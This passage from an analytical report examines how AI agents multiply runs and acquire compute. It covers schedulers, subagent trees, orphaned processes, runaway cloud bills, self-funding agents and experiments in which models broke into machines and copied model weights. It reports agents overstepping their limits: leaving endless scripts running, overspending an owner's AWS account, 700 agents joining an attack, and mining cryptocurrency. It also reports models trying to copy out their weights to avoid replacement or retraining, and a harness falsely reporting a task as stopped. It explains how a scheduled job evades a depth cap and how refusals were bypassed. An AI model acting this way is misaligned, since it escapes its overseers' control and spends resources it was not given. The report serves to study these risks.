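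A prompt can also outlast the model it was written for. A Hermes job with no fixed model runs on whatever model the user has selected when the job fires. Given an instruction such as "deal with anything urgent", last spring's model might have sent a polite message, while its successor might start cancelling orders. The new model may well have better judgement, but a user who switched models for her chats may not have thought about her scheduled jobs. Jobs can also remain after their owners leave a firm. OpenClaw stops the next run if the owner's account no longer exists, and an administrator can reassign the job.

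### What agents did with their schedulers in *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos*, the two-week study from February 2026 that included Ash and Flux, gives some evidence on whether agents use these tools on their own initiative. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents in OpenClaw. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had email, access to a chat server, and its own always-on cloud machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. The agents had 30-minute heartbeats and could edit their own instructions and schedule jobs.

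The agents rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to keep working towards their goals, which surprised the researchers. People started most of what the agents did. The agents tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, and Ash did this even after being told to act autonomously.

It was much easier to get the agents to waste resources on request. One researcher, who didn't own the agents, made four attempts to trap them in a loop:

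- **Watching files.** Ash had to keep checking for recently changed files until there were none. It found one, waited about three minutes and stopped, which was a reasonable response.
- **Watching a file that it kept changing.** This was the request that led Ash to leave two endless scripts running. The file was HEARTBEAT.md, so somebody other than the owner had got the agent to keep rewriting the file that its own heartbeat read. The scripts only added the time, but a new task could have gone into the file in the same way.
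- **Talking to another agent.** Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
- **Relaying messages.** This request started the nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux. They moved on to a project that nobody had given them, a protocol for coordinating agents.

In a separate test, a researcher asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her. Both kept a file on her that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, until the email server stopped working. The agents did not warn the owner that their storage was filling up.

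In these cases, the agents created open-ended work without considering when it should end, though the work used few tokens. The whole relay used about 60,000 tokens, while OpenClaw estimates that a single heartbeat with full conversation history uses about 100,000. If the two figures count tokens in the same way, a default setting can use more tokens in its first half-hour than this attack did in nine days.

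The idea for these tests came from a false alarm. Two agents had been answering each other, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down, believing the agents were starting their own runs. In fact, a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going. The owner made this mistake even though the whole exchange was visible in a chat channel.

It is unclear how much the agents' tendency not to schedule their own work tells us about later models, but it does show that giving an agent a scheduler is not enough to make it act on its own. The scheduler was unreliable, and Ash had no working one for the first few days, which may explain part of the result. But the researchers installed a repaired version on 10 February, during the study, and afterwards saw no agent schedule its own work without explicit instructions.

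Beyond that, the finding is weak. It comes from a two-week study of two models in one harness, designed to find vulnerabilities rather than measure how often behaviors occur. The software around the models has also changed since then. OpenClaw's prompt now encourages the model to suggest schedules, and OpenAI built Dots to look for work between conversations. A model that never scheduled anything on its own initiative in February might do so routinely with a prompt like OpenClaw's.

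The agents' reluctance gave their owners only limited protection, because it applied only to what the agents did unprompted. Flux set up its indefinite job at the request of someone other than Flux's owner. The job lists of ordinary users would be better evidence about current agents, if those lists recorded who had asked for each job.

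## Subagents and the growth in the number of runs

A scheduled job adds runs one after another, while an agent that starts subagents adds runs that work at the same time, each of which may start more. Subagents are useful because one that reads forty files and returns a paragraph keeps those files out of its parent's context window, and several can finish a large job sooner than one agent.

### How one agent starts another

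Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains how delegation works in Claude Code. Suppose a programmer asks it to check a shop's payment code:

1. The model outputs a request for a subagent, along with a task that it has written itself, such as "Find any way a customer could pay twice for one order."
2. The harness opens a new context window. This contains the subagent's standing instructions, the task and usually the project's instruction files, but not the programmer's conversation.
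3. The subagent works through its own loop of model calls and tool calls.
4. The harness takes the subagent's final reply as its report, labels it as carrying no authority from the user, and passes it to the parent.
5. The parent carries on with the report in its context.

If the programmer typed "leave the refunds folder alone" earlier in the chat, the subagent receives that instruction only if the parent repeats it. The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.

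Claude Code's model can start a subagent without being asked when a task fits the description of an available one. OpenAI's *Subagents* says that Codex, by default, starts them only on explicit request. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a June release added a mode in which Codex may start them unasked. Subagent runs are developer-initiated when the programmer has specifically approved them, for example by asking for six and getting six, and delegated when the model chooses the number under a general permission.

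### What the child inherits and what the person sees

Permissions pass from a parent agent to its subagents more reliably than instructions do, because the harness enforces them. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a paper that examines coding agents as if they were operating systems, found that a subagent could write outside its workspace exactly when its parent could, in all 45 test runs. A programmer who switches off permission prompts for an agent therefore switches them off for all its descendants too. In Claude Code and Codex, switching them off also overrides stricter settings in a subagent's own definition.

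An operator can still give a subagent fewer tools than its parent has. *L3M* (2026), a design for a new harness, limits a child's permissions to those its parent has and requires the parent to lend the child part of its own budget. Starting more children therefore doesn't increase the total budget.

Subagents can also keep permissions that an operator has since withdrawn. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* explains that a subagent keeps a snapshot of what the person behind the request was allowed to do. If the operator later restricts that person's permissions, the subagent continues under the old ones, though new system-wide restrictions still apply to it.

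The person who started a parent agent can usually inspect its subagents. Claude Code shows running subagents as a tree and lets the user open any of their transcripts. When a subagent finishes successfully, its row disappears at once, but its transcript stays on disk for 30 days by default. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* describes a similar panel that lists both running and finished subagents.

A user who reads only the main conversation sees much less than the subagents report. In OpenClaw, results go up one level at a time, and each agent combines its children's reports before writing its own. A finding from the fifth layer of subagents passes through four other subagents and the main agent before it reaches the user, and any of them may leave it out.

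### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose each run starts *m* others on average. One initial run then leads to *m* children, *m*² grandchildren and so on, and the expected total is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*), as long as *m* is below 1.

| Average number of runs that each run starts (*m*) | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No finite value |

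The expected number of runs is very sensitive to *m* near 1. A new prompt that makes an agent slightly more likely to delegate could raise *m* from 0.9 to 0.99 and multiply the expected number of runs by ten. If *m* is above 1, a cap, a bill or a shortage of machines would still eventually end the growth.

Runs can be spread very unevenly across jobs, which the average doesn't show. Suppose each run has a 9% chance of starting ten others and otherwise starts none. Then *m* is 0.9 and the expected total is 10 runs per job, but 91% of jobs end after one run and the other 9% average 101. Someone who tried 20 jobs would have about a 15% chance of seeing no subagents, and might conclude that the agent never delegates.

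It also hides differences between tasks. If half of an agent's tasks have an *m* of 0.5 and the other half 1.2, the average of 0.85 suggests a total of about 7, but the number of runs in the second half would grow until something stopped it. The value of *m* can also change for many runs at once, because copies of one model tend to react alike. If a website goes down and each subagent responds by starting two helpers to investigate, *m* jumps to 2 for all of them.

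A cap gives a firmer bound on the number of runs. If each agent can start at most *w* children and the tree can go at most *d* layers below the first agent, the maximum is 1 + *w* + *w*² + … + *w*^*d*. With five children per agent, that is 31 runs at depth 2 and 156 at depth 3. OpenClaw's defaults of five children and a depth of five allow 3,906.

However, OpenClaw counts only active children. An agent whose five children have finished can start five more, so 3,906 is a limit on the size of the tree at any one moment, not on the total over a day. By default only eight subagents run at once, so most of a tree that size would be waiting. Claude Code allows three layers and normally 20 running subagents, with no limit on the total in a session. If each subagent took two minutes, 20 at a time could complete 600 runs an hour.

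### How a scheduled job gets round a depth cap

A depth cap limits how many layers of subagents can form below the original session. A scheduled job can open a new session, where the layer count restarts at zero.

In a tree with five children per agent and a depth of two, a run in the bottom layer can't start a subagent, but it may be able to store a job for 3 a.m. That job's run would be at the top of a new tree, with up to 30 more runs below it. If one run in every tree stores such a job, a tree of up to 31 runs will follow every night indefinitely, and each tree will stay within the cap. The formula then applies to whole trees instead of single runs, with an *m* of 1.

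A cap on depth therefore has to come with a restriction on scheduling. Claude Code removes its wake-up tool from subagents. It also removes the tools for creating cron jobs from subagents that run in the background, as most do. Forks are an exception because they get exactly the tools their parent has. Members of agent teams, a feature for longer-lived groups of agents, are another exception and keep the cron tools. A subagent that can run commands might also use the computer's own cron program, unless the sandbox prevents it.

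### Why children can outlast their parent

A parent agent uses the harness to start a child, which runs in its own loop, often in a separate process. The child's loop can continue after the parent's ends. Programmers call a process left running in this way an orphan.

Some software is designed to keep agents running after the user closes the window. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness for self-improving agents in which a background program owns all the sessions, so both the main agent and its subagents continue. Anthropic built Claude Code's background sessions to work the same way, so that a user can leave and come back.

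According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, explicitly stopping a parent's run also cancels its children and their descendants, but the children continue if the parent finishes or reaches its time limit. A 15-minute limit on the parent therefore doesn't stop its subagents after 15 minutes.

An orphan can still be an authorised run. If the programmer lets the parent finish and forgets about a child, the child is still a delegated run, but a child that carries on after she orders the whole tree to stop no longer has her permission.

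To stop a run and all its descendants, the software needs a record of which run started which, and this record has to remain after the parent ends. *L3M* records this in the names by placing each child's name under its parent's, so a search for the parent's name finds all its descendants. The software also has to block new starts before or while it stops the existing runs, or an agent could start a child just after the software had listed its children. It needs access to every machine where a child is running, and it has to check that each run has ended, because a request to stop can fail. OpenClaw reports how many children it stopped and how many it failed to stop, and leaves the person to retry the failures.

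A subagent may start again even after it has been stopped. OpenClaw automatically resumes recently interrupted subagents after its main program restarts, so a user who restarts the program to get rid of them may find them running again. Cloudflare's toolkit has a command that kills a running subagent, but the next call to that subagent restarts it. In Claude Code, a later message can restart a subagent that its parent stopped, but if the user stopped it, the harness rejects such messages until the user resumes it.

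The display can also be wrong. *Ring-0 by Default* tested how coding agents stop background tasks and found that Claude Code reported success and deleted the task from its list while the process kept running. In *Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state*, a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a reply apparently from Cursor's staff explained that subagents labelled "Stopped" were generally still running.

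Other users of that forum have reported orphaned processes. In *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal*, a user found that each subagent left a full Claude Code process running, although the same processes ended normally in the Mac's own terminal. *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* concerns ordinary commands that an agent had started, like Ash's scripts. After the user closed the editor, four of them ran for 19 to 25 hours or more, each using about 100% of a processor core. These reports show that orphans occur in everyday use, but not how often. The orphans look like ordinary software faults, with no sign that a model was trying to keep anything running.

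### Teams of a thousand agents

Authorised teams are now far larger than the trees in these examples. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 of Anthropic's agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. In September, dozens of agents directed by a researcher had taken 11 days to do the same on a platform built for such work. The larger team used general-purpose tools and had no researcher steering it, but it had some help from the earlier project, including 47 lemmas (smaller results used in the proof) that the first team had proved.

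The team had one lead and 999 helpers. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. Each also had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, which encouraged it to keep going.

The number of runs grew in this experiment without any branching. Anthropic fixed the size of the team in advance, and the tools Martin lists don't include one for starting more agents. The experiment shows that 1,000 agents can work together productively, but it doesn't show how many an agent would start if it could choose.

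Stopping this team would also have been easier than stopping a tree of the same size, because every call to the model went through one gateway outside the sandboxes. Anthropic could have cut off all 1,000 agents from the model by closing that gateway, without needing a record of which agent had started which.

The agents produced too much text for people to follow the work by reading it. The September team produced about 6 billion output tokens and the new team about 2 billion. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 11 years to read the new team's output. Anthropic instead used a classifier to check every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate software monitor to review the team's actions afterwards.

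Davenport, who has co-written a book on agents, thinks such teams should be illegal. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) argues that people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents, and gives the example of OpenAI setting about 10,000 to work on a single mathematical problem. Davenport is surely right that nobody can watch 10,000 agents, or even 1,000, in any detail. But the figure of ten is a guess, and the argument assumes that oversight means a person following each agent. In the Fermat experiment, people set the limits beforehand and software enforced them on every action. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the software misses, and a person is unlikely to notice a dangerous action it missed among 2 billion tokens.

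The Fermat proof also suited a large team unusually well, because the work divided into parts and a computer could check each one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with a clear request and a clear response. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, and the company's experiments with groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. The Fermat team, with a lead, 999 helpers and a list of 60 statements to prove, was much closer to the tool-like arrangement.

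### Recruiting agents that are already running

An agent can also get more help by persuading agents that are already running to join in, without starting new ones. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

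Recruitment changes what existing runs do, so the number of runs can stay the same while the number working on a project rises from 1 to 700. Caps on depth and the number of children don't apply, because no agent has asked the harness for a child. A recruited agent also keeps its own permissions, which may include access that the recruiter lacks. Since the recruiter is not its parent, stopping the recruiter and all its descendants leaves the recruited agent running.

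In Claude Code, sending a message to a finished subagent starts a new run of it with its old conversation intact. Resuming a subagent this way doesn't count as starting one, so the harness allows it even when 20 are already running.

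## How agents obtain compute: cloud accounts, earned money and other people's machines

A laptop can run twenty subagents if the model itself runs on the model developer's servers, but an agent with a larger job needs more machines. It usually rents them through an account that a person has given it. A few people have built agents meant to pay for machines with money the agents earn, and researchers have tested whether an agent can break into someone else's computer and run a model there. However an agent gets its machines, the developer can still refuse its calls to the model unless those machines run the model's weights.

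### Renting a machine with one request

Provisioning means obtaining and starting machines. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, a program does this by sending a request signed with a secret key. The request names the type of machine, the software to load and the number of machines wanted. AWS checks that the key is valid and that the account may start those machines, which are usually running within minutes. The number is one field in the request, so requesting fifty machines takes no more effort than requesting one.

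AWS can't tell from a valid key whether a person or an agent sent the request. An operator can limit a key to reading files, but an agent with a key that can start machines can use them for any purpose, within any quotas and spending caps.

AWS charges for a machine until somebody shuts it down. The machine keeps running after the agent's run ends and after the key expires, since expiry only prevents further requests. Rented machines can therefore outlast the agent that started them, like the two scripts that Ash left behind in *Agents of Chaos*.

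### The DN42 bill

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 opened a request there and introduced itself as a friendly AI agent. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) gives a member's account of what followed.

The agent wrote that its user, JertLinc, had asked it to join the network, get fully connected and create an index of it. JertLinc had given it an AWS key that would expire the next week, which set its deadline. New members register through a git repository (a shared store of files that records every change), but the agent's system instructions prevented it from writing code in one, so it asked an administrator to do this step. The members pointed it to the registration guide and closed the request. When it replied that it couldn't write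 code there without its user's explicit permission, they told it to ask for permission.

Some members were suspicious. One thought the talk of a deadline sounded like a scam. Another worried that making an index meant scanning, or probing every machine on the network for services that respond. Scans are fairly common on DN42, though, and many members don't object to them.

The agent later submitted a registration and rented five large AWS machines for the scan. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud, describes the machines as redundant. Meanwhile, the members amused themselves by misleading the agent, trying to make it waste outgoing traffic, and setting tarpits, traps that feed a language model endless useless text. The agent built a website with notes on how people in the chat channel behaved.

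JertLinc shut the agent down after 24 hours and received an AWS bill for $6,531.30. The bill later fell to $1,894, and JertLinc asked for donations.

Machine rental alone probably doesn't explain the original sum, which comes to about $54 per machine per hour over 24 hours and five machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of two H100s, which are powerful AI processors, at $5–8 an hour. At that price, $54 an hour would rent at least 13 H100s, and a network scan doesn't need any. A likelier cause is outgoing data, which AWS charges for by the gigabyte. A scanner sends huge numbers of small messages, and the members were trying to make this one send more.

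The job also had no practical size limit. DN42's IPv6 addresses come from a block of 2^120, or about 1.3 × 10^36. A scanner checking a billion addresses a second would need about 40 billion billion years to finish, and five scanners would still need about 8 billion billion. A sensible scan covers only a tiny part of the block, but an agent told to index such a network can always use another machine.

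It isn't clear that the agent broke any instruction. It followed its rule about git repositories at first, and its later registration broke the rule only if JertLinc had not agreed by then. JertLinc had supplied a key that could start the machines, and the agent's first post mentions a deadline but no budget. The agent apparently didn't need explicit permission to spend thousands of dollars, though it did need permission to edit a text file, a change anyone could have undone. JertLinc may have given it a private instruction about cost, since Lan Tian had to deduce what JertLinc intended. If not, these were delegated runs by an agent with poor judgement.

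### Larger bills that took longer to notice

JertLinc found out within a day, but overspending can go unnoticed for months. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a job using Anthropic's Claude that went 860% over budget and failed. That implies a budget of roughly $190,000. Amazon sells software for controlling such costs, but *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nobody noticed the spending for nearly five months. If the spending was spread evenly over that time, it came to about $12,000 a day, nearly twice the DN42 bill.

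People with much less money have also run up unexpected costs. The OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss Amid Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that this happened to OpenClaw users in China because their agents ran continuously.

These agents didn't have to deceive anybody to use so much compute, because they had valid access to an account and whoever was paying wasn't monitoring their usage. The account owner could still cut them off, which is harder to do with an agent that has its own money.

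### Agents that pay their own way

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources without continued human participation. In the cycle they describe, the agent earns money online, pays for its model calls and machines, and spends any surplus on starting copies of itself elsewhere. It also changes its methods when an income source fails or a platform bans it.

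They divide the path to such an agent into four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools on a sponsor's accounts | End the process or revoke the credentials |
| 2 | Hold money and cover its own costs | Shut down the machine or account it depends on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on new machines | Remove copies faster than new ones start |
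| 4 | Also change its own strategies and code | The same, while the agent adapts to each countermeasure |

The agents described so far are at level 1. An agent at level 2 needs somewhere to keep its money, and a bank is an awkward choice because the agent has no legal identity. Qu and colleagues expect it to use a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with the key can control. Some companies already sell access to models or machines for cryptocurrency. But however much money a level 2 agent has, its hosting company can still stop it by switching off its one machine.

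Who controls the copies at level 3 depends partly on where their income goes. If each copy has its own wallet, the person who launched the first one has no financial control over the rest. If they all share a wallet with that person, he or she can stop them by emptying it. In a third arrangement, each copy keeps a private reserve and pays its creator part of any surplus, like a tax. Qu and colleagues expect the shared-wallet and taxed arrangements to appear first because they make money for the people who build the agents.

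These agents don't fit neatly into the distinction between delegated and unauthorised runs. If someone tells an agent to keep itself running and then loses interest, its later runs are still delegated. If the person withdraws permission, the runs become unauthorised, but by then there may be no account to close. Someone can therefore authorise an agent and later be unable to stop it, without anyone having disobeyed an instruction.

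### How long the money lasts

An agent supports itself financially if its expected income at least covers its costs. Qu and colleagues count spending on model calls, outside tools, machines and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

An agent that falls short of this can still keep going for a while. If it has funds *B*, costs of *c* an hour and a smaller income of *r* an hour, its funds shrink by *c* − *r* every hour, so it lasts

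*B* / (*c* − *r*) hours.

An agent with $100, costs of $2 an hour and no income can run for 50 hours. If it earns $1.50 an hour, it can run for 200 hours, and at $1.90 it can run for 1,000, or about six weeks. At $2 an hour it breaks even, and its balance no longer limits how long it can run. When income nearly covers costs, a small fall in the price of machines can allow an agent that would have run out of money within days to last for months.

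The formula applies only when income arrives steadily. If the agent earning $1.50 an hour instead gets a single payment of $252 at the end of each week, it runs out of money after 50 hours, before the first payment. An agent that makes a profit on average can also run out of money after a bad week.

Copying makes a loss-making agent run out of money sooner. Two copies that share $100 and each lose $0.50 an hour last 100 hours, while a single copy would last 200. A profitable agent, however, can use its earnings to fund more copies. Suppose each copy earns $2.50 an hour, spends $2 an hour, keeps $100 in reserve and starts another copy whenever it has saved a further $100 to give it. The number of copies then doubles every 200 hours, so one copy becomes 32 after 1,000 hours.

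That calculation assumes that the 32nd copy earns as much as the first. It won't if all the copies write the same kind of blog post for the same readers. Competition among them may push their income below their running costs well before anyone tries to stop them.

### What agents have actually earned

In one of the attempts that Qu and colleagues collect, an agent belonging to a developer named Benavides published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, an average of about $1.20 an hour. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a single A100, an older AI processor that can run a small but capable model, costs $1–2 an hour. The blog income was therefore about equal to the smallest plausible compute bill.

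The $200 is income before the other costs, so the agent may not have made a profit. It also covers only one week. A website can ban an account that posts 2,000 articles in seven days, and the agent would then have to find other work.

Agents have obtained much larger sums through cryptocurrency, but these are harder to interpret. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and wallet, became a "crypto millionaire", according to a BBC headline that Qu and colleagues cite. Another project, Spore.fun, lets agents with wallets reproduce and compete. Most such agents have a single source of income, typically a joke currency that people buy because an AI issued it. An agent can get rich this way, but later agents are unlikely to attract the same attention as more of them try it.

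An agent with a wallet can also lose money quickly. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* (pashpashpash) describes how the owner of an OpenClaw agent kept it in a box for weeks, got bored, and then gave it $50,000, access to trading and the advice to have fun. The reported loss is nine times what the owner put in, so the agent's holdings must have grown enormously first, or it could reach more money than the wallet started with. An agent that relied on such funds to rent servers could lose them over a weekend and stop running.

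Asking people for money has brought in less. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026), an agent in a public experiment called the AI Village, reported on day 371 that the agents' campaign for Doctors Without Borders had raised $115 from three supporters. The money was for the charity, but at $2 an hour it would have run one agent for about two and a half days.

Ordinary paid work looks like the most durable source of income. On the Remote Labor Index, a test using real freelance projects, the best agents completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard in 2025. Qu and colleagues cite this as evidence that agents are still far from supporting themselves. Models have improved a great deal since then. The index also measures success across many kinds of work, whereas an agent needs only one kind that pays. Qu and colleagues make this point in response to the objection that self-sufficiency is too difficult.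 They add that no good benchmark yet compares an agent's earnings with its costs, which determines whether it survives.

Another objection is that developers have little reason to build an agent they can't control. Qu and colleagues reply that independence from any one platform protects a developer's income, and that some people will release such agents as an experiment, much as Bitcoin began. The second reason seems stronger. A developer who wants the profits will probably keep enough control to collect them and correct mistakes, while someone running an experiment may not.

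The other objection is that governments and cloud companies will shut these agents down. Qu and colleagues reply that central control affects how common such agents are, but not whether they exist. That is probably true, but limiting their number still matters a good deal, because ten self-sovereign agents writing poor blog posts are a much smaller problem than ten million. Qu and colleagues worry that even a few could matter if crime earns more than honest work, since an agent that keeps adjusting its methods to raise its income may gradually turn to fraud without anyone asking it to. They think training a model to respect the law would reduce this risk but not remove it.

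### Copying a model onto somebody else's machine

An agent that breaks into someone else's computer can get compute without a cloud account or income. Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether models could break into a computer and then set up a working copy of a model on it. They say no one had previously shown a model doing both from start to finish.

In the basic test, the researchers prompted the agent to break into a second machine from the one it started on and install a copy of the model files, the software needed to run them and the agent's harness. The second machine ran a web application with a single deliberate weakness. The researchers switched off the harness's approval prompts, and nobody helped the agent during the run. They counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered requests.

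The researchers tested four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The closed models ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied the largest of the four Qwen models instead of themselves.

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
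|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
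| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The success rate of Claude models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and stronger models have come out since. The older Claude models mostly failed at the copying stage, after they had broken in. Claude Opus 4 got full control of the target in all 36 attempts but produced only two working copies. Copying involves moving large files and getting a server to start, which are ordinary engineering tasks that developers are eager for their models to do well.

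Success rates that exclude refusals show what a model can do when it complies. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 82 attempts (15%) and the largest Qwen model in 7%. But refusals were inconsistent. That Qwen model refused 62% of the time in the basic test, never in a second test and 78% of the time in a third, and presenting the task as a competition or a safety evaluation could get around its refusals. Anyone with an open model's weights can also train it not to refuse.

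### Whether the copies could keep spreading

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They took machines on which the largest Qwen model had installed itself and had each copy attack a new target with a different weakness. Excluding refusals, 9% of these second-generation attempts produced a working copy, as did 6% of third-generation attempts. With refusals included, the third generation produced 6 copies from 421 attempts (1.4%).

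In a separate demonstration, researchers gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. Without human help, the agent copied itself to the United States, and later copies reached Finland and then India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still able to continue.

As with a tree of subagents, whether copies spread depends on how many further copies each one makes, on average, before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to make another. Each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failed attempts take no longer, a copy that survives undetected for 17 hours can replace itself. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in that time, enough for about 14 further copies.

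All of this assumes an endless supply of suitable targets, which agents don't have for now. The researchers named the target in the prompt, gave it one simple weakness and left out the defences that a company would normally have. They also supplied a machine with powerful AI processors. Few computers on the internet have these, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones that are also easy to break into is probably the main obstacle. The experiment shows that the steps work when somebody provides the machines, but it gives little idea of how far an agent would get if it had to find them itself.

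### Being told to replicate and choosing to

Every agent in these tests was told to copy a model, so the results show ability and are almost no evidence of whether an agent would do it unprompted. Air and colleagues consider two threats. One is deliberate use, such as a criminal telling an agent to spread, which requires only that the agent be able to do it. The other is an agent that starts copying itself on its own initiative.

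Some models have tried to copy themselves in experiments. Zhang and colleagues (2025) put models under operational pressure and gave them access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software for running many copies of a program. More than half of the models tried to replicate, but such clusters are designed for adding copies, so some of these attempts may have been a reasonable way to keep a service running. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced.

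Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that pressure. The contrast suggests that the tendency depended heavily on the situation, which the researchers had constructed to bring the behaviour out.

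The UK's AI Security Institute found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, although models told to do the component tasks went from succeeding 5% of the time in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The lack of attempts is mildly reassuring about the models of the time, but the evaluations don't cover the much more autonomous agents that people have been running in 2026. An agent also doesn't have to replicate to take compute without permission. For example, an agent called ROME mined cryptocurrency on its developer's processors during training.

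### Why a frontier model is harder to host

An agent built on a closed frontier model would first have to obtain its own weights, which its developer guards. Copying an open model is much easier. In some of the tests, the agent downloaded the files from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of moving them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this.

The weights then have to fit in the memory of a server's AI processors, and a model with more parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) needs more memory. The largest Qwen model in the tests has files of about 119 gigabytes, so it ran on two H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The two newer, smaller Qwen models each ran on a single A100, and could also run on a very good gaming computer.

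Developers of closed models mostly don't publish the models' sizes. If one has a trillion parameters at one byte each, its weights alone take up 1,000 gigabytes, which requires 13 H100s. One server commonly holds only eight, so the agent would need more than one server, with fast connections between them. Renting the 13 H100s would cost roughly $32–52 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. An agent with $100 and no income could run for two or three hours, compared with 50 to 100 hours on a single A100.

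So an escaped agent might do better to run a smaller model than its own, as Claude Opus 4.6 in effect did when it installed Qwen. But the new agent would have Qwen's abilities, and its weights would not carry over Claude's goals. An agent that cared about its goals could put them in the prompt and trust the weaker model to pursue them. It could instead train a smaller model to imitate its own, but the training would take extra compute before the smaller model saved any.

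This obstacle is shrinking. Qwen3.6-27B is less than a quarter of the size of the older Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and it succeeded more often.

### Why more compute helps with almost any goal

Some researchers expect agents to seek compute even if nobody tells them to. The argument goes back to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Air and colleagues give a short version. An agent with a long task does better if it keeps running, controls more resources and is less likely to be shut down, whether the task is to cure a disease or to sell insurance. An agent that plans well enough will notice this and try to get more compute as a means to its goal, even if it doesn't want compute or survival for their own sake.

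The argument is convincing about what would be useful, but for most tasks there is a point past which more compute isn't worth its price. Suppose an agent is looking for a proof and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. Ten attempts give it a 65% chance of finding one. Ten more raise that to 88%, and another twenty raise it only to 98.5%. An agent asked to summarise one page gains almost nothing from a second machine.

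It therefore matters who pays for the compute. JertLinc's agent had an open-ended task and a key to somebody else's account. An extra machine might help with the index, and the agent's instructions gave it no reason to avoid the expense. It had no evident desire to survive or gain power, and an agent can overspend like this through carelessness alone. With an explicit budget, the same agent would have had a reason to stop at one machine.

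An agent that would benefit from more compute may not try to get it. The idea may not occur to it, or its training may have made it strongly averse to taking what it hasn't been offered. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could schedule their own work but rarely did. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate, but they expect this to change as developers train agents on longer tasks, where staying in operation and having more resources help more often.

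A self-sovereign agent is poor evidence for either side of this dispute. Qu and colleagues assume that its developer sets its goal, typically to survive or make money, and that the agent doesn't rewrite it. Such an agent buys machines because a person told it to keep itself going, whereas Omohundro's argument is about agents given other goals.

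## Unauthorised running on a developer's own machines

An agent working inside an AI company may already be close to everything it needs to run its model, because the company's data centre holds both the model's weights and the processors to run them. An agent that escapes onto the internet has to find a powerful enough machine first.

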